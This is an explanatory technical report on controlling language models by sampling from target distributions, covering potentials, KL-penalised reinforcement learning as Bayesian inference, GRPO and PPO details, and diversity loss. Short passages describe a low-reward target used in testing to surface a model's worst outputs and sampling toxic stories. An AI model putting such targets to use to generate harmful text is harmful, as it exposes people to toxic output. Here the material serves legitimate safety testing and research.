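# Controlling language models by sampling from a target distribution

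## What does it mean to steer a language model towards a target distribution?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Running it repeatedly produces whole texts, some often and most hardly ever, so the model also defines a probability distribution over texts. Controlling the model means changing that distribution, for example to make insults rarer, to make correct proofs more common, or to make replies always end in valid code. Developers usually do this indirectly, by adjusting the training or the prompt and inspecting the output. They can also do it more explicitly, by writing down the distribution they want, called the target distribution, and then looking for a way to draw texts from it or from something close to it.

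The target is normally the original model's distribution with some texts made more probable and others less probable. Hardly anyone writes a target from scratch, because the original model already contains grammar, knowledge and variety that nobody could put into a formula.

### The probability of a whole text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Multiplying them along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

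p0(x) = p0(x₁) × p0(x₂ | x₁) × … × p0(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Here x is a text of n tokens, the bar means "given", and p0 is the base model, the language model before anyone controls it. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) start from the same identity and conclude that picking tokens one at a time from the next-token probabilities yields a correct sample from the distribution over whole texts. When there is a prompt, all these probabilities depend on it, though the notation leaves it out.

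This section and later ones use a toy model with two tokens, A and B, in which every text is two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After B, A and B each have probability 0.5. So the text AA has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the other three texts have a total probability of 0.28.

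### Potential, target, normalising constant, energy

The potential, φ(x), is a non-negative score for a whole text, and it specifies how much to raise or lower that text's probability. Multiplying the base model by the potential gives numbers that no longer add up to one. Dividing by their sum repairs this, and the result is the target:

σ(x) = p0(x)φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x)φ(x), summed over all texts x

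The sum Z is the normalising constant, which many papers call the partition function. It equals the average potential of texts sampled from the base model.

Suppose our only requirement is that the toy model's texts end in B. The potential is then 1 for texts that end in B and 0 for all others.

| Text | p0(x) | φ(x) | p0(x)φ(x) | σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.444 |
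| BA | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.556 |

Z is 0.18, the probability that a text sampled from the base model passes the test. The test removes the texts that fail without changing the relative probabilities of the rest, so BB is 1.25 times as likely as AB in both the base model and the target.

The main reason for building the target as a product is that, of all distributions that contain only passing texts, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence (defined below) from the base model. A similar result covers requirements on averages, such as a set proportion of texts mentioning women. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, derive the distribution that meets such a requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the base. It is again the base multiplied by a potential, this time an exponential one.

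Much of the literature describes target distributions in terms of energy, a concept borrowed from physics. The energy of a text is the negative logarithm of its unnormalised probability, E(x) = −log(p0(x)φ(x)), so a likely text has low energy. With natural logarithms, BB has energy 2.30 and AB has 2.53, while AA and BA have infinite energy. Papers that use the term "residual energy" mean only the potential's contribution, −log φ(x). Energies are convenient for combining several requirements, because multiplying potentials is equivalent to adding their energies. Dai and Du recommend composing learned models this way, but caution that the components' accuracy and relative scales limit how well it works.

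### The main kinds of target

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) collects the targets used for fine-tuning and controlled generation. The table gives the most common ones in the notation of this report, which writes 1/β where the paper writes β.

| Target | Potential φ(x) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1 if x passes a test, otherwise 0 | A dialogue system that must never swear |
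| Reward-tilted model | exp(r(x)/β) for a reward r | Following human preferences as a reward model scores them |
| Classifier posterior | p(y given x), a classifier's probability of label y | Product reviews with one star |
| Infilling | p0(ending given x) | Text that leads naturally into a fixed ending |
| Power distribution | p0(x) to the power α − 1, with α > 1 | Favouring texts the base model already finds likely |
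| Low-reward target | exp(−r(x)/β), or 1 if r(x) is below a threshold | Finding harmful outputs during testing |

A smaller penalty coefficient β gives the reward more weight in the tilted model. If the toy model's texts get a reward of 1 for ending in B and 0 otherwise, the share ending in B rises from 18% to 37% with β = 1 and to 92% with β = 0.25. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted model approaches the filtered one.

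The classifier posterior follows Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, the classifier supplies the likelihood of the label, and Z is how often the label occurs among the base model's texts. Infilling works the same way, with the fixed ending in place of the label. In their infilling experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the sampler produce 15 tokens to come before 10 given ones.

The power distribution needs no outside score. Karan and Du prove that it differs from low-temperature sampling, with which it is easily confused. Low-temperature sampling is a standard setting that raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises at every step. In the toy model with α = 2, squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 95.2% for AA and 3.7% for texts starting with B. Squaring token by token gives 93.0% and 5.9% respectively. Texts starting with B are less likely under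 the power distribution because B's probability is split between two texts of middling probability, and each is squared separately. Low-temperature sampling squares B's total probability before it is split.

The low-reward target differs from the reward-tilted one by a minus sign. A developer can sample from it to see what a model's worst outputs look like. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to generate harmful text could use it too.

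### Why the target is hard to sample

A potential applies to finished texts, but a language model produces one token at a time, so there is no finished text to score when it picks the first token. Simply forbidding tokens that break the constraint can give the wrong distribution, as the toy model shows. If the base model chooses the first token as usual and A is then forbidden in second place, every text passes, but 80% are AB and 20% are BB, whereas the target has 44.4% AB and 55.6% BB. The proportions are wrong because the first token is chosen without accounting for how likely the base model is to put B second, which is 10% after A and 50% after B.

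The correct rule multiplies each next-token probability by a ratio of averages:

σ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = p0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × (average φ of completions of x₁ … xₜ) / (average φ of completions of x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

For an opening A this gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.444, which is the correct value. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) derived the rule for neural language models but judged that sampling with it token by token would take too much computation to be practical. Their vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and their continuations were 40 tokens long, so computing Z exactly would mean summing over roughly 10¹⁸⁸ texts for each prompt. A model can learn to estimate the missing averages for partial texts. A later section covers these estimates, which are called twist functions.

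Filtering is easier to handle in some models than in others. In *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) compare neural models with probabilistic finite-state automata, simple text generators that have a fixed number of internal states. For an automaton, one can work backwards from the end of the text and compute exactly how promising each state is. A neural network has no such list of states to work through. They also describe an extreme case, in which the potential checks whether a binary string satisfies a cryptographic condition. Checking a finished string may be easy, but an autoregressive model, which generates from left to right, has no chance of learning from examples how to produce such strings.

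We can still compute p0(x)φ(x) for any finished text x with one run of the base model and one of the scorer. To compare the probabilities of two texts under the target distribution, we need only the ratio of these numbers, because Z cancels. Most of the sampling algorithms in later sections rely on these two facts.

### How far an approximation is from the target

Since exact sampling is rarely feasible, one works with an approximation q, which may be a retrained model or the output of a sampling procedure. The usual measure of its distance from the target is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

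- Reverse KL: KL(q‖σ) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/σ(x)). It punishes q for producing texts that the target makes unlikely.
- Forward KL: KL(σ‖q) = Σ σ(x) log(σ(x)/q(x)). It punishes q for missing texts that the target produces.

Forward and reverse KL can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always writes BB has a reverse KL from the toy target of only 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because BB is an acceptable text. Its forward KL is infinite, because it never writes AB, which is also acceptable. The untouched base model has an infinite reverse KL, because it mostly writes texts that fail the test, and a forward KL of 1.71. The shortcut that forbids A in second place has a reverse KL of 0.27 and a forward KL of 0.31. Anyone who reports only reverse KL can therefore miss mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs although many would be acceptable.

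### Where the idea comes from

Language models of the form "base model times potential" existed before people used them for control. Deng and colleagues trace the form to Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu, who worked on whole-sentence models in 2001, and to Wang and Ou, who applied it to speech recognition in 2018. In 2019, Parshakova and colleagues wanted to train models with little data. They trained a small recurrent network on 5,000 binary strings that all contained a certain motif, but only 4.5% of the strings it generated contained the motif. They then fitted a potential that penalised the motif's absence, drew samples from the resulting target and trained a new network on them, which produced the motif in 95.9% of its strings. Deng and colleagues instead learned the potential by training a classifier to tell human text from the output of a 12-layer transformer. On books and news, the combined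 model predicted text better than the transformer alone, and human judges preferred its continuations. In both papers, the target was meant to match the training data more closely than the base model did, and neither paper dealt with anyone's preferences. Parshakova and colleagues did already warn against maximising the score, as reinforcement learning would, because that would concentrate probability on a few texts.

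Several papers applied this idea to human preferences. The clearest is *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which argues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the standard method for fine-tuning chatbots, implicitly targets the reward-tilted model. The next section gives the derivation. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the argument to a general view of alignment as conditioning a base model on evidence about what people want.

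### Choosing the target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues also separated modelling from inference, two jobs that reinforcement learning tends to merge. Modelling means writing down the target, and inference means drawing samples from it or training a model to resemble it. The same target can be used with many kinds of inference. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until ordinary sampling comes out close to σ, while decoding-time methods leave the weights alone and correct the samples. Dai and Du distinguish these methods by whether the computation is done once, during training, or again for every input.

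Each job can go wrong by itself. Suppose the designer of the toy model wanted texts with no A in them and wrote "ends in B" as a rough stand-in. A perfect sampler then returns the unwanted AB 44.4% of the time, and more computing power will not help. The designer needs a different potential, and a later section covers badly chosen targets like this one. Now suppose the test is right but the sampler is approximate. Every output passes the test, so reading outputs one by one reveals no error, but they appear with the wrong frequencies. Fixing this takes a better algorithm or more samples.

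The choice of target is in principle independent of how one approximates it, as Korbak and colleagues hold, but in practice people change the target to make it easier to reach. Zhao and colleagues wanted toxic stories from TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters, and first restricted the target to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Getting an exact sample by drawing from the base model and discarding failures could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. To compare training methods, they switched to a potential equal to the classifier's probability of toxicity, partly because it gives a smoother training signal, but this defines a different distribution that includes milder stories. The penalty coefficient β also makes it harder to separate the target from the method of approximating it, because it looks like a training setting but is part of the target.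 Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on how to choose such values.

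## Why is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty a form of probabilistic inference?

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error: the system acts, a reward scores the outcome, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model the outcome is a text x, and the reward r(x) often comes from a second model that predicts which texts people prefer. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, so that training maximises

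J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p0)

where q is the model in training and E_q is the average over texts sampled from it. This looks like a compromise between two goals. It is also, exactly, a search for the reward-tilted model of the previous section.

### The derivation

Take the tilted distribution σ(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z and work out the reverse KL from it:

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log q(x) − log σ(x)]

= E_q[log q(x) − log p0(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

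= KL(q‖p0) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(q)/β

The second line replaces log σ(x) with its three parts, the third collects the first two terms into a KL divergence, and the fourth uses the definition of J. Rearranging gives

J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q‖σ)]

Z does not depend on q, so the only way to raise J is to reduce KL(q‖σ). J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when q equals σ, and for any other q it is lower by exactly β KL(q‖σ). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity in this form. The identity also holds when q is limited to distributions that a particular neural network can represent, and the best of these is the one with the smallest reverse KL from σ. When the model is given prompts, each prompt has its own σ and Z.

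An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm samples texts and raises or lowers each one's log-probability in proportion to its reward. With the penalised reward r(x) − β log(q(x)/p0(x)), it also reduces the reverse KL, even though this reward changes whenever q does and reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward. The dependence on q adds a term to the gradient, but *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) shows that this term averages to zero because the probabilities in q always add up to one.

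### The two-token model again

Let the reward be 1 for texts that end in B and 0 for the others, and let β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.455. Then exp(r/β) is 9 for texts ending in B and 1 for the rest, so Z = 0.82 + 9 × 0.18 = 2.44. The share of texts ending in B rises from 0.18 to 1.62/2.44 = 0.664, and the highest possible J is 0.455 × ln 2.44 = 0.406. The table compares the tilted model with three others.

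| Model q | Average reward | KL(q‖p0) | J(q) | Shortfall β KL(q‖σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.226 |
| Tilted model | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 1 | 1.715 | 0.220 | 0.186 |
| Always BB | 1 | 2.303 | −0.048 | 0.454 |

A model that always writes BB gets the full reward, but the KL penalty lowers its score below the base model's. Without the penalty, it would tie with the filtered model for the highest score.

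At the optimum, every text has the same penalised reward. For BB it is 1 − 0.455 × ln(0.369/0.1) = 0.406, and for AA, which earns no reward, it is 0 − 0.455 × ln(0.295/0.72) = 0.406. If one text had a higher penalised reward than another, moving some probability from the second to the first would raise J.

### Prior and evidence

The tilted model has the form of Bayes' rule, with p0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. In the toy model, the prior odds of ending in B are 18 to 82. Evidence that is nine times as likely for a text ending in B raises the odds to 162 to 82, which is again a probability of 0.664. Halving β squares the factor of nine to 81, which has the same effect as adding a second independent piece of evidence of the same strength, and the probability rises to 0.947.

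Korbak and colleagues make this precise with a yes-or-no variable O, which is 1 when a text counts as optimal. They set p(O = 1 given x) = exp(r(x)), with β = 1 and rewards that are never positive, so that the result is a valid probability. For other values of β, one divides the reward by β first. The probability of the evidence then obeys

log p(O = 1) = log E_q[p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x)] ≥ E_q[log(p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x))] = J(q)/β

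The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Statisticians call the right-hand side a variational bound, or evidence lower bound. Variational inference raises such a bound by adjusting q when the exact posterior is too hard to compute. The gap between the two sides is KL(q‖σ), so fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference with the language model as q.

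The restriction on the sign of the reward matters little, because subtracting the highest reward from all rewards satisfies it without changing σ. The subtraction introduces a constant factor that also appears in Z, so it cancels. In the toy model, the probability that O = 1 is then 1 for texts ending in B and 1/9 for the others.

How literally to take the evidence depends on the reward. If r(x) is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that x is inoffensive, and β is 1, the tilted model is the classifier posterior from the previous section, and the evidence is literal to the extent that the classifier is right. A preference score has no such interpretation, because nobody has observed an event with probability exp(r/β). *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the exponential a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" that is popular because it is mathematically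 convenient. The identity still holds for any reward, but the objection means that Bayes' rule cannot justify a particular reward scale or β.

### From control theory to chatbots

Control theorists had this result before anyone applied it to language models. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) studied agents that choose the probabilities of what happens next and incur a KL penalty for departing from the "passive dynamics", which is how the system behaves when left alone. In one example, the passive system is a fair coin and heads carries a penalty of 1. The agent does best by biasing the coin to land heads 27% of the time. This gives a total penalty of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the fair coin and 0.69 for a coin that never lands heads. In general, the best action multiplies each passive probability by a score for how desirable the next state is, and this makes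 the equations linear. On a graph of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method computed shortest paths about five times as fast as a dynamic programming algorithm adapted to the same problem.

Todorov worked one step at a time, while Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost of a whole trajectory as a KL divergence. The best distribution over trajectories is the uncontrolled one multiplied by exp(−cost) and renormalised, and its total cost is −log Z. This is the formula above with β = 1 and the sign reversed. In one of their test problems, the task was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The optimal controller moves the first block left or right with equal probability, whereas a planner that only minimised the number of moves could always choose the same side.

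Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought this work together under the name "control as inference" and supplied the optimality variable that Korbak and colleagues later used. In Levine's basic version, the prior makes all actions equally likely, so the KL penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, the spread of the agent's choices. Replacing that uniform prior with a language model gives the objective J.

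Jaques and colleagues had already applied the penalty to sequence models in 2017. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. They gave three practical reasons for the penalty, none based on Bayes' rule: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps texts within the range where the reward model is reliable, and it preserves coherence in tasks where the human raters judged only style. They stated the formula for the optimal model without deriving it and used it to judge how well their training worked, as discussed below.

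*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes direct preference optimisation as learning from preference data without an explicit reward model. The method solves the same formula for the reward, giving r(x) = β log(σ(x)/p0(x)) + β log Z. Because log Z cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, developers can put the trained model in place of σ and fit its probability ratios directly to people's choices.

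### Is it the divergence that makes the recipe work?

Korbak and colleagues go beyond the identity and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They appeal to what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which each of two things occurs without the other. They say that maximising reward without the KL term leads to degenerate models, while minimising a divergence without maximising reward works well. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success, and that "reinforcement learning" is a redescription that fits one choice of reward. Because J and the reverse KL are the same quantity up to a constant and a change of sign and scale, experiments on the standard recipe can't separate the two explanations, so the argument needs evidence from other methods.

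Their example of the second kind is generative distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021. It starts from an explicit target and minimises the forward KL, with results that Korbak and colleagues judge comparable to those of penalised reinforcement learning. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues examined whether this method is really a form of reward maximisation. The update looks like a policy gradient with p0(x)φ(x)/q(x) as the reward, but the average of that ratio under q is Z for any q that covers the target, so training cannot increase it. This half of the argument holds, although the method still benefits from reinforcement learning's tools. Its gradients are as noisy as those of reinforcement learning, and subtracting a baseline, a standard trick from that field, made training more stable and satisfied the constraints better.

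Korbak's thesis adds that distribution matching is strictly more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback, though the two differ mainly in the choice of divergence. Any target p0(x)φ(x)/Z is also the tilted model for the reward r(x) = β log φ(x), with a reward of minus infinity where φ is 0. The usual example of the greater generality is a requirement that half of all texts mention women, which nobody can score by looking at one text. But once someone has worked out the exponential potential that produces the 50% share, β times its logarithm can serve as an ordinary reward. Distribution matching still allows other divergences, while the standard recipe uses reverse KL.

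The other half, that reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates, has held up less well since 2022. It still applies to training against a learned or imperfect reward. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, expected incoherent text if they maximised a sentiment score without a constraint. But many developers now train models to reason using rewards that mechanically check the final answer, and some of these developers leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. DeepSeek's earlier run from the base model Qwen2.5-32B had reached 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DAPO's training took the same model from nearly 0% to 50%, so it did not degenerate into nonsense without the penalty.

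This does not show that removing the penalty helps, because the paper's breakdown includes no separate test of the penalty. It starts from a standard algorithm at 30% and attributes the gain to five other changes. Early runs with standard algorithms also partially collapsed, with the answers to some questions becoming nearly identical. The developers countered this by loosening a limit on upward updates, without returning to the base model.

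Researchers still differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets its coefficient β to 0, citing evidence of better performance, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, which has no KL penalty, by default. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also omits the penalty when training a mathematical proof checker from the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview, but *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps it.

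When β is 0, the base model drops out of J and no target distribution remains. Dymetman points out that with a pass-or-fail reward, every distribution over passing texts has the same average reward, which is the maximum possible. In the toy model, "always AB", "always BB" and the filtered model all score 1. Any positive β singles out one best distribution, but at 0 the result depends on the starting weights, the step size, the sampling and when developers stop training. Korbak and colleagues called collapse unavoidable, which is right when a single text has the highest reward. When many texts tie, the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it, though models trained this way often do lose diversity, as the next section describes.

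The double dissociation therefore explains less than it was meant to. A model can get very good at a checkable task with no penalty, so the divergence is not the general reason this kind of training works. It does explain why a chatbot trained on a flawed preference score can still write like its base model. Korbak and colleagues themselves mention a regularity that their view does not explain. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(q‖p0) throughout training.

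### What the algorithms actually optimise

The identity describes the best possible q, but a training run may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues measured this gap on a 124-million-parameter model, using a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the known reward. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the fine-tuned model's reward was clearly lower than the optimum's at the same KL from the base model. Longer training closed most of the gap.

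Their other settings suggest how far away the formal target can be. They scaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the base model's texts and used β = 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. One extra standard deviation of reward then multiplies a text's relative probability by exp(1/0.03), or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base model, so they did not all reach the single optimum. For some experiments the researchers therefore adjusted β during training to hold the KL at a chosen level, such as 10 nats for sentiment, which meant that the target changed during the run.

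Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which in language-model training normally subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token. These penalties add up to log(q(x)/p0(x)) for the whole text, as the derivation requires. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the later algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, puts the penalty in the training loss instead, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. One reason, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that a penalty that accumulates over tokens may discourage long answers. But GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each answer, so it penalises a long answer no more than a short one with the same average deviation, and its objective is no longer J.

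GRPO also samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model solves a question half the time and 0.14 when it solves it 2% of the time, so the tilt is steeper for the harder question and changes as the model improves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found another bias in GRPO's updates that can make incorrect answers progressively longer.

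Both algorithms clip their updates: they stop rewarding a change in a token's probability once it exceeds a set ratio, usually 20%. In DAPO's example, a token with probability 0.01 is rewarded for rising only as far as 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Clipping affects which solution training reaches, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty because it doesn't define a target. It compares the model with the previous round's version rather than with p0, so many small updates can still move the model any distance from p0.

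### When the environment is random

A language model that writes a text by itself controls every step, because choosing a token simply adds that token to the text. Many other agents act in environments that also depend on chance, where conditioning on success can mislead. Levine shows that the posterior changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, as if the agent could influence chance events.

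Suppose an agent picks between a safe action with reward 1 and a gamble with reward 3 or −10, each with probability one half. Both actions have equal prior probability, and β is 1. The gamble's average reward is −3.5, so it is the worse choice. But its average potential is (e³ + e⁻¹⁰)/2 = 10.0, against e¹ = 2.7 for the safe action, so the posterior gives it a probability of 79%. Under the same posterior, the gamble almost never loses. This happens because the rewards are exponentiated before they are averaged, so one very good outcome can outweigh an equally likely disaster. A single choice with a pass-or-fail reward does not have this problem, because the action with the higher average potential also has the higher chance of passing.

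Levine's remedy is to restrict q so that the agent can change the probabilities of its actions, while the environment's probabilities stay at their true values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same fix for what it calls optimism bias. The environment's probabilities then cancel out of the variational bound, which leaves the average reward minus the KL divergence between the agent's choices and its prior. In the example, the probability of gambling falls to about 1%. The identity J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q‖σ)] still holds, but q can no longer equal σ because the agent cannot control the environment's random outcomes. The best achievable J is therefore 0.32, while log Z is 1.85.

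The same distinction matters for a language model that calls tools or talks to people, because the transcript then contains replies that the model did not write. Reinforcement learning on real interactions draws those replies from the environment, so it automatically satisfies Levine's restriction. A method that reweights whole transcripts by exp(r/β) lacks this restriction and will favour risky actions that happened to turn out well.

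*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises how the standard inference framing handles an agent that does not yet know how its environment behaves. Conditioning on exponentiated rewards treats the environment's probabilities as known, but such an agent also has to act in ways that help it learn them.

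## Why does training lose diversity, and which objectives preserve it?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually raises a model's success rate per attempt, but it can reduce the number of problems the model solves when it gets many attempts. Researchers track this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a theorem prover with GRPO. Its pass@1 rose from 55.3% to 70.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. The trained model had almost stopped writing some correct proofs that the base model occasionally found.

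### Pass-or-fail rewards

As the previous section explained, a pass-or-fail reward by itself gives a varied model no advantage over one that repeats a single passing text. A KL penalty does. For any model q that produces only passing texts,

KL(q‖p0) = KL(q‖σ) + log(1/Z)

where σ is the filtered model and Z is the base model's pass rate. Every other fully passing model therefore pays a larger penalty than σ, by exactly its reverse KL from σ. Dymetman also works out how fast the tilted model approaches the filtered one as β shrinks. The forward KL between them is log(1 + e^(−1/β)(1 − Z)/Z), which in the toy model falls from 0.41 at β = 0.455 to 0.08 at β = 0.25 and 0.0002 at β = 0.1.

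The reverse KL from the filtered model is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted model always keeps some probability on failing texts. Standard language models do too, since their last layer gives every token a probability above zero. Training can't minimise this divergence, because it is infinite whether a model fails once in a million attempts or half the time.

Another problem with shrinking β is that a varied model and a collapsed one get nearly the same score on the objective J. At β = 0.01, the toy model's filtered version scores 0.983 and a model that always writes BB scores 0.977. A model that writes AB and BB in the right proportions but fails 1% of the time scores only 0.974. The collapsed model therefore scores higher than the varied one unless training can remove the last failures without losing variety.

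### When the network cannot represent the target

Dymetman makes the same point with five possible outputs, of which the first three pass. The base model gives the five outputs probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, so the filtered model gives the first three 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model is close to the filtered model, with a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.07, and its outputs pass 93% of the time. A second candidate puts 88% of its probability on the third output. Its distance is 0.54, but its outputs pass 98% of the time, and it has the higher J once β drops below about 0.064.

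The filtered model would beat both candidates if the network could represent it, but often it can't. The network would have to give each continuation the right probability wherever correct texts branch, which is harder than memorising one correct text by making the right next token likely at each step.

Dymetman shows the consequences in a small experiment. Each text has three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2, and passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third. It can pass reliably only by copying each token or by always writing the same text. Dymetman started from a base model that passed about 35% of the time and computed the gradients exactly over all 27 texts.

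| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 19 texts |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, and roughly 49% of its probability is on six passing texts that the trained model stops producing. At small β, the trained model's total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, although a bigram model exists within 0.37. Dymetman concludes that the objective moved the model away from better options. But the bigram model with the lowest forward KL passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model, and a user who needs correct answers might well prefer the collapsed trained model.

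Training can eliminate whole strategies in the same way. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group a model's answers into strategies and prove that a KL penalty cannot preserve several of them when the reward gap between the best two is large relative to β. Suppose a base model tries two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 60% of the time. The filtered model uses them in the ratio 60 to 40. Suppose also that training can change how often the model tries each strategy but not how often each one succeeds. Weighting each strategy by exp(success rate/β) then maximizes J, and with β = 0.05 the ratio is about 400 to 1.

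### Training towards the filtered model

The forward KL from the filtered model, KL(σ‖q), is finite for any standard language model, so a developer can minimise it directly. The downhill direction is

−∇KL(σ‖q) = E_q[(σ(x)/q(x) − 1) ∇log q(x)]

Distributional policy gradient follows this formula. It samples texts from the model being trained, weights each by σ(x)/q(x), and raises or lowers its log-probability accordingly. Suppose the toy model has nearly collapsed and writes BB 90% of the time, AB 1% of the time and failing texts otherwise. AB then gets a weight of 44.4 and BB a weight of 0.62. Subtracting 1 from each weight gives 43.4 and −0.38, so the update raises AB's probability strongly and lowers BB's slightly, although both texts pass. But this correction happens only when the model samples AB, about once in a hundred attempts, so the gradient is very noisy.

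Kruszewski and colleagues prove that if all the samples come from the base model instead, the method reduces to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers generate answers, discard the failures and train on the rest. They prefer to sample from the model being trained because its answers pass more often as it improves, and because a fixed set of samples makes overfitting more likely.

Khalifa and colleagues' 2021 method, generative distributional control, applies distributional policy gradient to pretrained language models. To keep training stable, they replaced the model that supplied the samples only when the estimated divergence from the target had fallen. Korbak's thesis extends the method to models that take prompts and tests it on translation, summarisation and code generation.

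Generative distributional control also handles requirements on a whole population of texts, such as the earlier example of a fixed share mentioning women. The exponential target is p0(x) exp(λ f(x))/Z, where f(x) is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 otherwise, and one chooses λ to give the required share. In the toy model, 20% of texts start with B. Raising that share to 50% requires exp(λ) = 4, which makes the target 45% AA, 5% AB, 25% BA and 25% BB. Rewarding an opening B without a penalty would push the share to 100%. When there are several requirements, each has its own λ, and one can fit them together by adjusting them until the averages over a reweighted batch of base-model samples match the required values.

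For a single feature with base share s and desired share μ, the closed formula is λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − s)/s). Dymetman recommends the same formula for setting β in pass-or-fail training, with λ = 1/β and s equal to the base model's pass rate. A developer who wants 90% of outputs to pass needs β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. Using the same β for both models would target different pass rates.

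In 2023, Go and colleagues generalised the training method to f-divergences, a large family that includes both kinds of KL. Each member has the form Σ σ(x) f(q(x)/σ(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the update weights each sampled text by −f′(q(x)/σ(x)). The same program can then train with different divergences by changing only f.

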